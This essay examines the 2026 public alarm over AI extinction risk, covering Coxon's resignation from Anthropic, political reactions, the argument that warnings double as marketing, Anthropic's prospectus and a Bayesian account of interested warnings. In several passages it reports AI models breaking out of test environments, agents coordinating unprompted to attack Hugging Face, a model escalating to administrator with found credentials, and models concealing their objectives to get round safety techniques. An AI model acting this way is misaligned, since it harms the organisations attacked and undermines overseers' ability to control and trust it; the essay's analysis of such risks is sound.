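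Within hours Hubinger publicly agreed and gave his figure of more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at the company, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

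The audience was enormous. Axios counted more than 110 million views within days, and by Thursday afternoon Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, put the total above 150 million. (X counts a view each time a post appears on someone's screen, so the number of people was smaller, though some news reports treated the two as the same.)

Coxon's personal sacrifice became part of the story. Anthropic employees have to stay six months before they own any of the shares in their pay package, and he left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills. He was still two months from owning any of those shares, so Forlini slightly overstates the sacrifice in saying that he gave them up. He probably still gave up a great deal of money, since a stock-market flotation was approaching. Mills reports that he kept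 his shares in OpenAI, which many retellings leave out. A general boom in AI stocks could still make him richer, although a ban on the kind of AI he warned about would presumably make him poorer.

Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* reports that Coxon prepared his announcement, giving The Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, guesses that Coxon also asked safety groups to spread the word. On the same day, Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher who warns about AI, appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast. Lambert says it all looked like a well-executed media campaign, but he believes that Coxon acted in good faith and that nobody involved expected such a reaction. The preparation is poor evidence of bad faith, because someone who sincerely thinks that everybody may die also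 has good reason to call a newspaper first.

Television gave the warnings a face and familiar images. Anderson Cooper interviewed Coxon, and TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) summed up his message as no need to worry about AI wiping out the world "... yet". In an interview reported in CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, he said that the development of AI "doesn't look that different" from *Terminator* or other science fiction. The comparison gives viewers an immediate image, but it suggests robots with guns, which are not what most AI researchers fear. The singer Sheryl Crow told her Instagram followers to take him seriously, and by Wednesday he had a Wikipedia article.

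Hubinger's estimate changed as the media repeated it. He had written "I personally think". On PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar paraphrased him as saying "we think", which made one man's estimate sound like a collective finding. A few minutes later the presenter attributed a "roughly 10 percent" chance to Coxon. CBS News' headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, combined the figure with a "could" from a different sentence of Hubinger's post. Read literally, the headline gives the chance that AI is capable of killing everyone, whereas Hubinger meant the chance that it will. Professional journalists made all these changes to a post of a few lines within about a day, and none looks deliberate.

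### The political response

People grew suspicious as quickly as they grew alarmed. Some took Hubinger's post for fear marketing ahead of the share sale, and others saw a political operation. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, had already described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts now suggested a coordinated "psyop" connected with the election season and with competition from open-source AI.

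Other politicians accepted the warning. Senator Bernie Sanders said on the Wednesday that the people building the technology admit it could threaten humanity's future, and promised a bill. Republican senator Ted Cruz, who rarely agrees with Sanders, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. On Saturday 12 September Amodei himself called on AI companies to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk echoed him, according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026); share prices fell.

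Trump answered on Monday with six posts on his own network. He called himself "the Hoax Buster" and said the fear of AI destroying the world was wilder than the "Global Warming Scam". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The same day he phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, during an on-stage interview in Los Angeles, and assured thousands of technology executives over the speaker that "the robots will not be taking over". Beck would have recognised this as the staging of safety. Trump also asked the public to fear a different catastrophe instead, in which the United States slows down and loses the AI race to China.

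He also asked why AI companies would want regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". His adviser Sacks says companies such as Anthropic make these claims to raise money and to obtain rules that suit them. That is hard to reconcile with the question, because rules that suited the companies would not bankrupt them.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes a bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar published on 23 September. It would permanently prohibit artificial superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would need federal approval before deploying such systems, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. The bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human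 cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This definition puts into draft law an idea that Good had raised as speculation. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, and one said an existential catastrophe was the "most likely outcome" of the present course. The bill has little chance of passing in a Republican Congress.

On 4 October, Trump announced a federal "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He had met the heads of the largest AI companies the week before, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The force's main purpose is to keep the United States ahead in a technology he called bigger than the Industrial Revolution. He also said it would protect American lives, but The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence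 Force* (2026) found no statement of its powers and no specific plans for oversight. The announcement, three weeks after his "hoax" posts, is not enough to show that he changed his mind, but presidents do not usually need to be seen organising a response to a danger they consider imaginary.

### Why this warning spread

Hardly anything in Coxon's post was new. Hinton had left Google in 2023 to say much the same. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", which drew about a million views in two days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports both figures. Hubinger's number was not new either. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers in which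 the typical respondent, asked specifically about losing control of AI, gave a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly severe.

Coxon himself thinks it was "a question of timing". That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that models had broken out of their testing environments and gained access to real computer systems. In the best-known case, hundreds of AI agents, without being told to, worked together to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Lambert compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, and says that events like this one had dried the ground out.

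Lichtenberg puts more weight on the data centres that run AI. Americans had come to resent them for reasons unconnected with extinction, mainly electricity bills. Polls showed opinion turning in February and March 2026, and by September 71% or more opposed having a data centre nearby, more than opposed a nuclear power station. When Hinton spoke in 2023, the public was still mostly amazed by ChatGPT. By the time Coxon posted, many people already disliked the AI industry and were ready to believe something terrible about it.

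Both explanations are plausible, but they have trouble explaining why an open letter in July 2026 caused far less stir. More than a thousand employees of AI companies signed it (Lichtenberg gives 1,100 and Nolan 1,300), including co-founders of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI, all of them far more eminent than Coxon. By then the break-out at OpenAI had already happened and data centres were already unpopular.

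The letter's wording may explain much of the difference. Its signatories used policy language, asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, while Coxon wrote that AI could kill us all. He was also one identifiable person giving up a job, and Ramkumar thinks his departure from the whole industry mattered most. Hubinger then said that Coxon was right, when he could have kept quiet or distanced himself.

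Chance probably played a part as well. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it, and they repeat it because it seems plausible. A small early advantage, such as a few large accounts sharing a post in its first hour, can determine which of several nearly identical messages spreads widely. With one success and four or five failures to compare, nobody can say how much was luck. Lichtenberg rightly concludes that a cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience does not make him more credible than Sharma.

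This fits Beck's account well. The argument had hardly changed in years, and it became a political fact mostly because of how it was presented and to whom. The break-outs are a partial exception because, besides being useful for staging, they were real events that harmed a company and gave people some evidence that AI systems can act against their makers' wishes.

### Who defines the danger?

Employees of the AI companies do most to define the risk, since they build the systems, run the tests and decide what to publish. Journalists depend on them heavily. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) calls the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but also says it would be reckless to ignore people who can see unreleased models. Because of who was making the claim, Axios passed it on without being able to check it. This is defensible in the short term but bad as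 a permanent arrangement.

People also disagree about how working at such a company affects someone's judgement. Marks presents the concern of senior staff as a reason for everyone else to worry, presumably because they know the most. Lambert, who has many acquaintances in the industry, says that people at these companies operate with "a religious energy" and that living in that environment distorts anyone's view of technical progress. An insider could be better informed, have a distorted view, or both. Access to the models is a better reason to believe Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence than to accept his forecast.

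The range of voices in the academic literature is also narrow. Jascha Bareis and his team reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk from the databases Scopus and Web of Science. They asked how the papers define AI and risk, how they handle time and probability, and what material and political conditions they assume. According to the University of Fribourg's announcement, Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026), computer scientists and some analytical philosophers dominate the discussion. Many of their papers describe AI in human terms and calculate probabilities of disaster, but few consider the infrastructure, companies or politics that such a future would require. The team acknowledges that critics exist but publish outside these databases, so the choice of databases explains part of the one-sidedness. Even so, a civil servant searching them for expert opinion would find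 the same narrow group.

Oldenburg and Papyshev compared three camps by reading one manifesto from each: a text by MIRI for people who fear extinction, one by the investor Marc Andreessen for those who want faster progress, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) for critics of AI's present harms. They examined how each text envisions the future, society and science, and how much room it leaves for human choice. MIRI foresees machines that disempower and wipe out humanity, Andreessen foresees abundance, and DAIR wants communities to be able to refuse harmful technology. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three camps treat AI's course as predetermined, which narrows the options that governments consider. Their own evidence partly contradicts this. MIRI calls for an international halt, which would make no sense if nothing could stop AI, and Oldenburg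 and Papyshev themselves say that DAIR does not regard AI as inevitable. Three texts are also weak evidence for a claim about three movements. The comparison shows more convincingly that each camp has a different idea of who loses if things go wrong.

Almost nobody outside the companies has a right to demand information from them. Nolan mentions an exception. Before selling shares to the public, Anthropic and OpenAI must publish a prospectus describing the risks to the business, possibly including existential ones. Anyone can read it, but the law requires it for the benefit of potential investors, and citizens worried about being killed by AI have no equivalent right to information.

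### What counts as proof

Forlini complained that Coxon's post was vague and lacked "receipts", meaning emails, screenshots or specific incidents. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "fomenting fear", and another reporter observed that he had revealed no non-public information about either company. They have a point, but Coxon had made two claims that need different evidence. Internal emails could help to show that a company is behaving irresponsibly, but no document could prove that a system which does not exist yet will kill people, and proof of that would come too late. Coxon would also have found it hard to supply receipts for his complaint about Anthropic, since he objected to its taking part in the race and did not allege any particular misconduct.

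Westerstrand and her colleagues used a test from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that honest communication makes three claims: that what the speaker says is true, that the speaker means it, and that it is right by the norms of the situation. A speaker who fails any of these may be manoeuvring for advantage. The researchers tested the argument that AI surpassing human intelligence is possible, perhaps inevitable, and could cause extinction if people fail to control it. They found the argument problematic on all three counts and warned that it could draw money and attention towards "a hypothetical technology that does not exist".

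Their case against its truth depends largely on the philosophy of mind. They argue that intelligence and self-consciousness are not properties of brain matter, so engineers cannot produce them by copying how the brain works. But the extinction argument requires only a system that plans and acts effectively, whether or not philosophers would call it intelligent or self-conscious. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so while that question remained unsettled. The article is most valuable now as a record of how critics saw the warnings in the winter after the 2023 statement, when they could still describe the danger as purely hypothetical.

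The political fight is largely about who has to supply the proof, and the two positions closely match Beck's two philosophies of safety. The Sanders bill would require a company to satisfy a federal department before deploying an advanced system. Trump's approach lets the company go ahead unless someone shows that there is a danger, and he has already called the main candidate for such a danger a hoax.

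Nobody has a good answer to who would be responsible for the harm. Extinction would leave no one to sue or be sued, so the prison sentences in the Sanders bill are for breaking the rules beforehand. For smaller disasters, Lambert wants companies to face punishment if their systems commit crimes, even unintentionally. Bode suspects that talk of runaway machines helps companies avoid such punishment, because it makes a badly designed product seem like a force of nature. The companies say that they cannot stop alone and that governments must act, while the American president says there is nothing to act on. This is close to Beck's "organized irresponsibility", except that some of the people who continue to make the dangerous decision say publicly that it should not be theirs.

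### Producers who announce the danger

In Beck's usual cases, the people who produce or oversee a danger play it down, and campaigners, scientists or foreign governments make it public. The British government reassured the public that beef was safe, and the Chinese government concealed SARS. With AI, some of the loudest warnings come from the people producing it, while a government denies the danger and many critics of the industry accuse it of exaggerating. Scientists who worked on the atomic bomb also warned about it but, unlike AI companies, were not selling what they had made.

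The reversal is less complete than it looks, because some of the warnings came from individuals rather than companies. Marks wrote in a personal capacity, the DeepMind engineer who endorsed the Sanders bill said he was not speaking for his employer, and Coxon had already resigned. If Coxon is right that executives are more frightened in private than in public, they are still playing down the risk to some extent, even as they warn of it. But chief executives signed the 2023 statement, and Amodei called for a slowdown under his own name.

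Part of the explanation may be that the warnings mostly concern a future product. A farmer who admitted in 1996 that his cattle might have BSE could not sell them, but an AI company can warn about superintelligence and still sell today's chatbot, perhaps with added prestige. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. The focus on future products can't be the whole explanation, since both companies also disclosed the summer's break-outs, which involved systems they already had.

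Beck accused security agencies of inflating risks, but those agencies do not make the bombs they warn about. An AI company makes the hazard, raises the alarm and holds most of the evidence, which makes its statements unusually hard to discount. A sceptical neighbour can assume that a chemical plant is somewhat more dangerous than its owner says. But when an AI company says that its technology could end the world, the neighbour does not know whether it is overstating or understating the danger. The company has reasons to make the danger look smaller, because it wants to keep building, and may also have reasons to make it look larger.

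## Are the warnings a way of selling AI?

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, to criticize academics and journalists rather than companies. He complained that they believe everything a start-up promises and add only that the results will be terrible. These critics disagree with the company's sales staff about whether the future will be pleasant, but both groups tell the public that the product will transform the world. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel was still complaining in 2024 that critical researchers would rather study the latest hyped technology than things that are already hurting people.

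In Jacobin, Richard Seymour applied the term to people inside the industry. When an employee of an AI company warns that AI could kill everyone, the criticism and the hype have the same source. Others had made this argument well before the alarm of September 2026. In PopSci's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*, Dylan Baker, an engineer at the research institute DAIR, called the 2023 extinction statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff thought the signatories were bluffing, in effect shouting "hold me back!", as people do to look strong without having to fight.

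### How danger could sell a product

A machine that could wipe out humanity would need to plan, deceive, write software and outwit the people trying to stop it. So a listener who accepts the warning also accepts that the technology is, or soon will be, extraordinarily capable. Serazio jokes that if AI can end civilisation, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf".

If investors believe an AI company will soon do much of the world's intellectual work, they might pay almost any price for a share in it, and business customers might buy early for fear of falling behind. Serazio thinks AI companies need a claim this big because they are spending enormous sums on a business model that is still speculative, and they will recover the money only if people use AI for nearly everything. Making chatbots slightly more accurate will not lead to such wide use.

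News organisations also spread the claim for free. Marx (2026) argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that stories of rogue AI agents generate press and impress investors. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) repeats the linguist Emily Bender's remark to the BBC that the warnings are "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". People tend to discount a company's boasts but believe its admissions, and an extinction warning presents a very large claim about a product as an admission.

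Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) suggests in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* why such claims can last. Ordinary hype tends to fade when the product arrives and disappoints people. "Deep hype" concerns a transformation of civilisation too distant and vague to check now, while attention and investment continue. Extinction warnings share some of these features. Coxon and Hubinger gave dates, which makes their forecasts easier to check than most, but a forecast of "more than 10%" is not refuted if nothing happens.

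Something can be dangerous without being powerful. Asbestos is an example, and a chatbot that gives bad medical advice is dangerous because it is incompetent. A danger makes a product look good only when it comes from the product being too capable. The usual extinction scenario involves this kind of danger, which supports the critics' argument.

### Sincere people can advertise too

None of this requires anyone to lie. Seymour accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are speaking in good faith, and points out that people in the technology industry have said such things for years. Serazio calls the talk of doomsday part of the sales pitch "intentional or not". Rushkoff, despite his scorn, told PopSci of the people who signed the 2023 statement: "They mean well. Most of them." These critics are making a claim about what the warnings do, so proving that Hubinger is honest would not answer it.

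Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, makes a harsher claim. In *Dear AI Companies*, he imagines the Ford Motor Company publishing a slick report which warns that its pickup trucks may soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. Newport thinks Anthropic did much the same in its June 2026 report on AI systems that build other AI systems. He calls the practice "doom trolling" and argues that the companies are at fault whether or not they believe their warnings. If they believe their products could destroy the species, he says, they must stop at once and spend everything they have on stopping their competitors; otherwise, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

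The Ford comparison leaves out the danger from competitors, which makes the companies' position arguable. Ford's customers would be safe if another carmaker's trucks caught fire, but Anthropic's customers would die along with everyone else if another company lost control of a superintelligence. Newport's choice doesn't allow for someone who believes in the danger but still argues, as the builders usually do, that holding back alone would not help.

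Newport wants AI companies to behave like normal consumer businesses, explain what their tools are good for, and affirm that they do not intend to cause existential damage. A reader replied under his post that oil companies in the 1970s knew their business posed grave risks and went to great lengths to conceal it. Newport's advice would spare the public a lot of anxiety if AI is harmless, but if AI is dangerous, it would produce companies that know about the danger and keep quiet.

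### Two models withheld as too dangerous

AI companies have sometimes announced a model and then refused to release it because people might misuse it. These warnings were not about extinction, but outsiders could check them within months, which makes them a useful test of whether a claim of danger is an advertisement.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a piece of writing in fairly convincing English. The company published a small version and held back the full one, citing "concerns about malicious applications" such as fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. Some newspapers left out that uncertainty and described the program as an AI too dangerous to release.

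In August two young computer scientists from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, built their own copy of GPT-2 with about $50,000 worth of computing and put it online. OpenAI released the full model in November and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". OpenAI had overestimated the danger of GPT-2, but it was right about where the technology was going. People later used much better programs to mass-produce spam and fake articles.

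OpenAI gained worldwide attention and a good deal of ridicule from other researchers. In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in it. That order of events fits the view that the warnings were marketing, but the scare may have contributed nothing to the deal, since Microsoft could inspect the technology for itself and was also securing a large customer for its cloud computers.

Dario Amodei was one of the researchers behind GPT-2. In April 2026 his company, Anthropic, announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but chose not to release it to the general public. Anthropic said that Mythos had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access to a group of large companies and software maintainers so they could fix the flaws before attackers found them. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*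 observes that Anthropic's executives "finally seem to have scared themselves", and that they had also scared the corporations that license their products.

Outsiders largely confirmed the claim. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Mythos was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, though nobody was defending the network. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found. The strongest qualification came from the security company AISLE, which gave small, cheap models the pieces of code containing flaws Anthropic had publicised and found that they could spot several of the same problems. The skill was therefore less exclusive than the publicity suggested, but AISLE's result doesn't show that Anthropic invented it, because finding the right piece of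 code among millions of lines is a large part of the work and the small models didn't have to do that.

Anthropic gained a reputation for having the most powerful model in the world, and close relations with some very large customers. On 1 June, about eight weeks later, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted draft papers for a public sale of shares. But it also gave up general sales of its best product. It may also have restricted the model because it didn't have enough machines to serve everyone. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic has since admitted that it underestimated how much computing it would need. A company in that position could present a shortage as a virtue, but this is a guess about motive.

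In both cases the company gained attention, prestige and possibly money. But the danger, mostly absent in 2019, was mostly present in 2026. Anyone who dismissed all such announcements because of GPT-2 would have been badly wrong about Mythos.

### Does danger raise the price?

No published study appears to directly test the central claim, that extinction warnings make investors pay more or customers buy more. Researchers could test the effect on customers without much difficulty by showing people the same product with and without a warning from its maker, then asking how capable they think it is and what they would pay for it. For investors, they could compare share prices just before and after a series of warnings. Belsunces Gonçalves uses statements by industry leaders to develop a theory of how hype attracts venture capital, but does not measure how investors respond.

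Instead of such a study, critics cite valuations. Seymour (2026), in *The extinction pitch*, a reprint of the Jacobin essay, remarks that apocalyptic claims "haven't hurt" the companies' market value and puts Anthropic's at $965 billion. In November, Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares, and the first day's trading valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). But Anthropic was growing fast enough that investors would have valued it highly whatever its staff wrote on X. Its quarterly revenue had grown about twelvefold in a year, to $17 billion, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

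Extinction is also an odd financial risk, because investors can more or less ignore it. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called it "a doozy of a risk factor", but it would wipe out every other investment too. The risk gives someone choosing between Anthropic shares and government bonds no reason to prefer the bonds, since both would be worthless if everyone were dead. A high share price therefore doesn't show whether investors believe the warnings, dismiss them or find them attractive.

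Short-term price movements are no clearer as evidence. Share prices fell in September after Amodei called for a slowdown, but traders may have been reacting to the prospect of slower growth rather than the danger. Anthropic's shares dropped below the offer price within a week of the sale, according to Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026), but by 4 December they stood about 45% above it. Frightening news about AI came out both when prices fell and when they rose, so people can cite whichever movement supports their argument.

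Seymour even counts the July attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face as good publicity. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability, and Seymour says they did what the company had set them up to do. He adds that OpenAI "cannot have been unhappy with the resulting coverage". If he is right about the cause, potential customers learned from the coverage that OpenAI is careless with dangerous software, which would normally be bad publicity. Since he counts both triumphs and blunders as marketing, he needs some evidence that customers or investors responded well to this blunder.

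Serazio supplies some of the best evidence against a simple version of the claim that the warnings are marketing. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency. The commercials suggest that people let AI organise a book club, write a child's fan letter or help with a eulogy. This suggests that the companies' marketing departments don't think fear sells chatbots to the public. It doesn't refute Serazio, though, because investors may respond to a different message from the one that works on families watching television.

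Serazio calls AI a "deeply unpopular" technology, citing a 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center. In 2025, Pew found that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, up from 37% in 2021, while only a tenth were more excited than concerned. The extinction warnings are only one possible cause of this unpopularity, alongside fears about jobs and electricity bills. An unpopular technology can also still earn a great deal of money, because people buy many things from industries they dislike.

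If talk of extinction were good for business, we would also expect more businesses to use it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described fear of an AI takeover as "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped in 2018. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told The New Yorker in 2023 that the technology was no different from how microwaves work. Nvidia's market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, so playing down the danger evidently didn't keep the company from growing. But these companies were already rich and famous, and a young company trying to raise billions might have more use for a frightening story.

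Yet the young companies softened their language as they grew. Altman's essay *The Intelligence Age* (2024) described how AI would bring prosperity and did not mention extinction. The following month Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay on how well things could go, partly because he had a reputation as a doomer. They seem to have wanted to correct that reputation, at least in 2024.

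The warnings are at least a risky way to sell AI, because they also persuade some people to restrain the industry and give its opponents an argument to use. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* describes founders who told the public for years that their product could replace people or worse, and now seem baffled that the public believed them. Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'*, is certain that AI will not exterminate anyone, but expects the idea to help the movement against big technology companies. Eight days before it ran Seymour's essay, Jacobin published the journalist Garrison Lovely's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), which takes almost the opposite view. It accepts that AI poses existential risks and concludes that managing them will mean taking on the industry's concentrated power.

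### Do the speakers believe it?

The warnings could help sell AI whether or not they are sincere, but sincerity matters to anyone who wants to treat them as testimony. Some of the concern predates the products by years. In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, Altman told a conference that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be "great companies" in the meantime. OpenAI had nothing to sell until 2020, so he can't have been advertising a chatbot. Capital Brief quotes the remark as an example of his candour, and adds that if he was joking, it was ill-advised.

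He may still have been raising money. Seymour notes that fear of a dangerous AI was part of the justification for founding OpenAI as a rival to Google's DeepMind, and that early backers such as Elon Musk repeated it constantly. A warning can attract donors and recruits long before there are any customers, so the early date makes insincerity less likely but doesn't rule out self-interest.

Other people who give the warning have nothing to do with selling AI. Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop the methods behind today's AI, stayed at a university while many of his colleagues joined technology companies. Nate Soares of MIRI, which wants an international halt, wrote the companion piece to Marx's essay, arguing that the threat is real. Coxon gave up shares he would have owned two months later. They can have other interests, such as donations, book sales and a wish to be proved right. But they would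 not profit from a boom in AI sales, and some want a policy that would ruin the companies that sell it.

Journalists have reported that employees at AI companies are more worried in private than their companies are in public, which would be surprising if the warnings were only advertising. Axios wrote on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many people at both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. It reported that the companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones and have found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees think they can fix this, while others want training to stop.

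This is fairly strong evidence that the fear is genuine, and the report came out five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, too late to raise the offer price. A committed critic would reply that "we have something far more powerful, and we daren't show it to you" is a perfect advertisement, and it may well work as one. But it would be a strange advertisement to arrange, because an unreleased model brings in no subscriptions and the report gives governments a reason to intervene.

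On 30 November, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models (the most advanced ones) until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable.

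*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, roughly a twentieth of the six weeks. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues in the meantime. The delay therefore does almost nothing to protect humanity so far, and a cynic could call it a small sacrifice that produced a lot of flattering coverage.

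However, the delay's cost to Anthropic is better evidence of what Amodei believes than its benefit to everyone else. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its draft filing, stresses the need to keep releasing models to stay competitive and admits that the returns on safety spending are unclear. By that account, a six-week delay is a real sacrifice, though a bearable one because customers keep paying for the existing models. The delay is good evidence that Amodei takes the danger seriously enough to give up some money, but not that he would stop competing.

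### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published the prospectus for its share sale on 26 October 2026. Of its 335 pages, 93 deal with risk, against 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Mills gives the length as 69,800 words, against 15,600 for Meta. (The runner-up in that comparison, the quantum computing company Quantinuum, managed 50,400 words, so a long list does not require a threat to civilisation.)

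In those pages Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people within the company share the concern. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) picks out more specific admissions. Anthropic's models now write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it. The models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and the company's ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". The company also says that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic accident. Beck treated uninsurable loss as a mark of the new global risks, but he would not have expected a manufacturer to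 disclose it to shareholders.

The State of AI, a little-known news site, argued in September that Anthropic had been able to talk about existential risk with unusually few consequences, and that the prospectus would be different because the company's officers and directors have to sign it. That is true, but signing only discourages them from leaving risks out. If a company omits a serious risk and its share price then collapses, shareholders can sue, but hardly anyone sues a company for warning them too much. After Hubinger's post, Anthropic's lawyers could scarcely have left extinction out. Its inclusion is therefore weak evidence that the directors expect a catastrophe, though omitting it would have been strong evidence that the public warnings were insincere.

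The reports of incidents carry more weight, because they are statements of fact that an investor or a court could check. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests of their hacking ability. In one case a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and viewed someone's personal information. The company also said it had found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight, which a publicist trying to make them seem as menacing as possible would have left out.

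The view that the warnings are marketing has better support elsewhere in the prospectus, in a letter to prospective shareholders that the law did not require. Ortutay quotes the founders' description of AI as harnessing "cognition itself", and their remark that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good". This is the step from danger to power that Serazio describes, and it appears in a document whose purpose is to sell shares. Ortutay adds that Anthropic presents the offering as a way to help reduce the risks of AI. An investor who accepts this can put money into a technology described as dangerous and feel that the money is helping to prevent the harm.

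Nobody knows how many investors bought for that reason, and some may have been put off instead. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that some would value the shares less because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against a public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is the long-term benefit of humanity.

### How much to discount an interested warning

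To see how much a speaker's interest should matter, suppose you think there is a 20% chance that some danger is real, and then someone warns you about it. How much the warning should change your estimate depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely this person is to give the warning if the danger is real than if it is not.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 situations like this one, the danger is real in 200. A disinterested expert speaks up in 80% of the situations where the danger is real and 10% of those where it is not, so a warning is eight times as likely when the danger is real. The expert gives 160 true warnings and 80 false ones. A warning from this expert therefore raises the chance of danger from 20% to 67% (160 in 240).

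Suppose someone who profits from sounding the alarm warns with probability 0.9 when the danger is real and 0.6 when it is not, a ratio of only 1.5. If 200 of 1,000 possible dangers are real, this person will give 180 true warnings and 480 false ones. A warning therefore raises the chance that a danger is real from 20% to 27% (180 in 660).

| Who warns | Speaks if danger is real | Speaks if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance after silence |
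| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disinterested expert | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 67% | 5% |
| Interested party | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% | 6% |

Self-interest makes the warning much weaker as evidence, but the warning still raises the probability of danger from 20% to 27%. A warning should lower your estimate only if the speaker is more likely to give it when there is no danger than when there is. For example, a company might talk about doom while its products are harmless, then go quiet on legal advice once they are dangerous. Anyone who treats the AI warnings as a reason to feel safer has to argue that something like this is happening, because a motive to exaggerate is not enough.

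Silence from the interested party would also be evidence, because someone who gains by warning and still says nothing probably has nothing to warn about. In the example, silence would lower the estimated chance of danger from 20% to about 6%.

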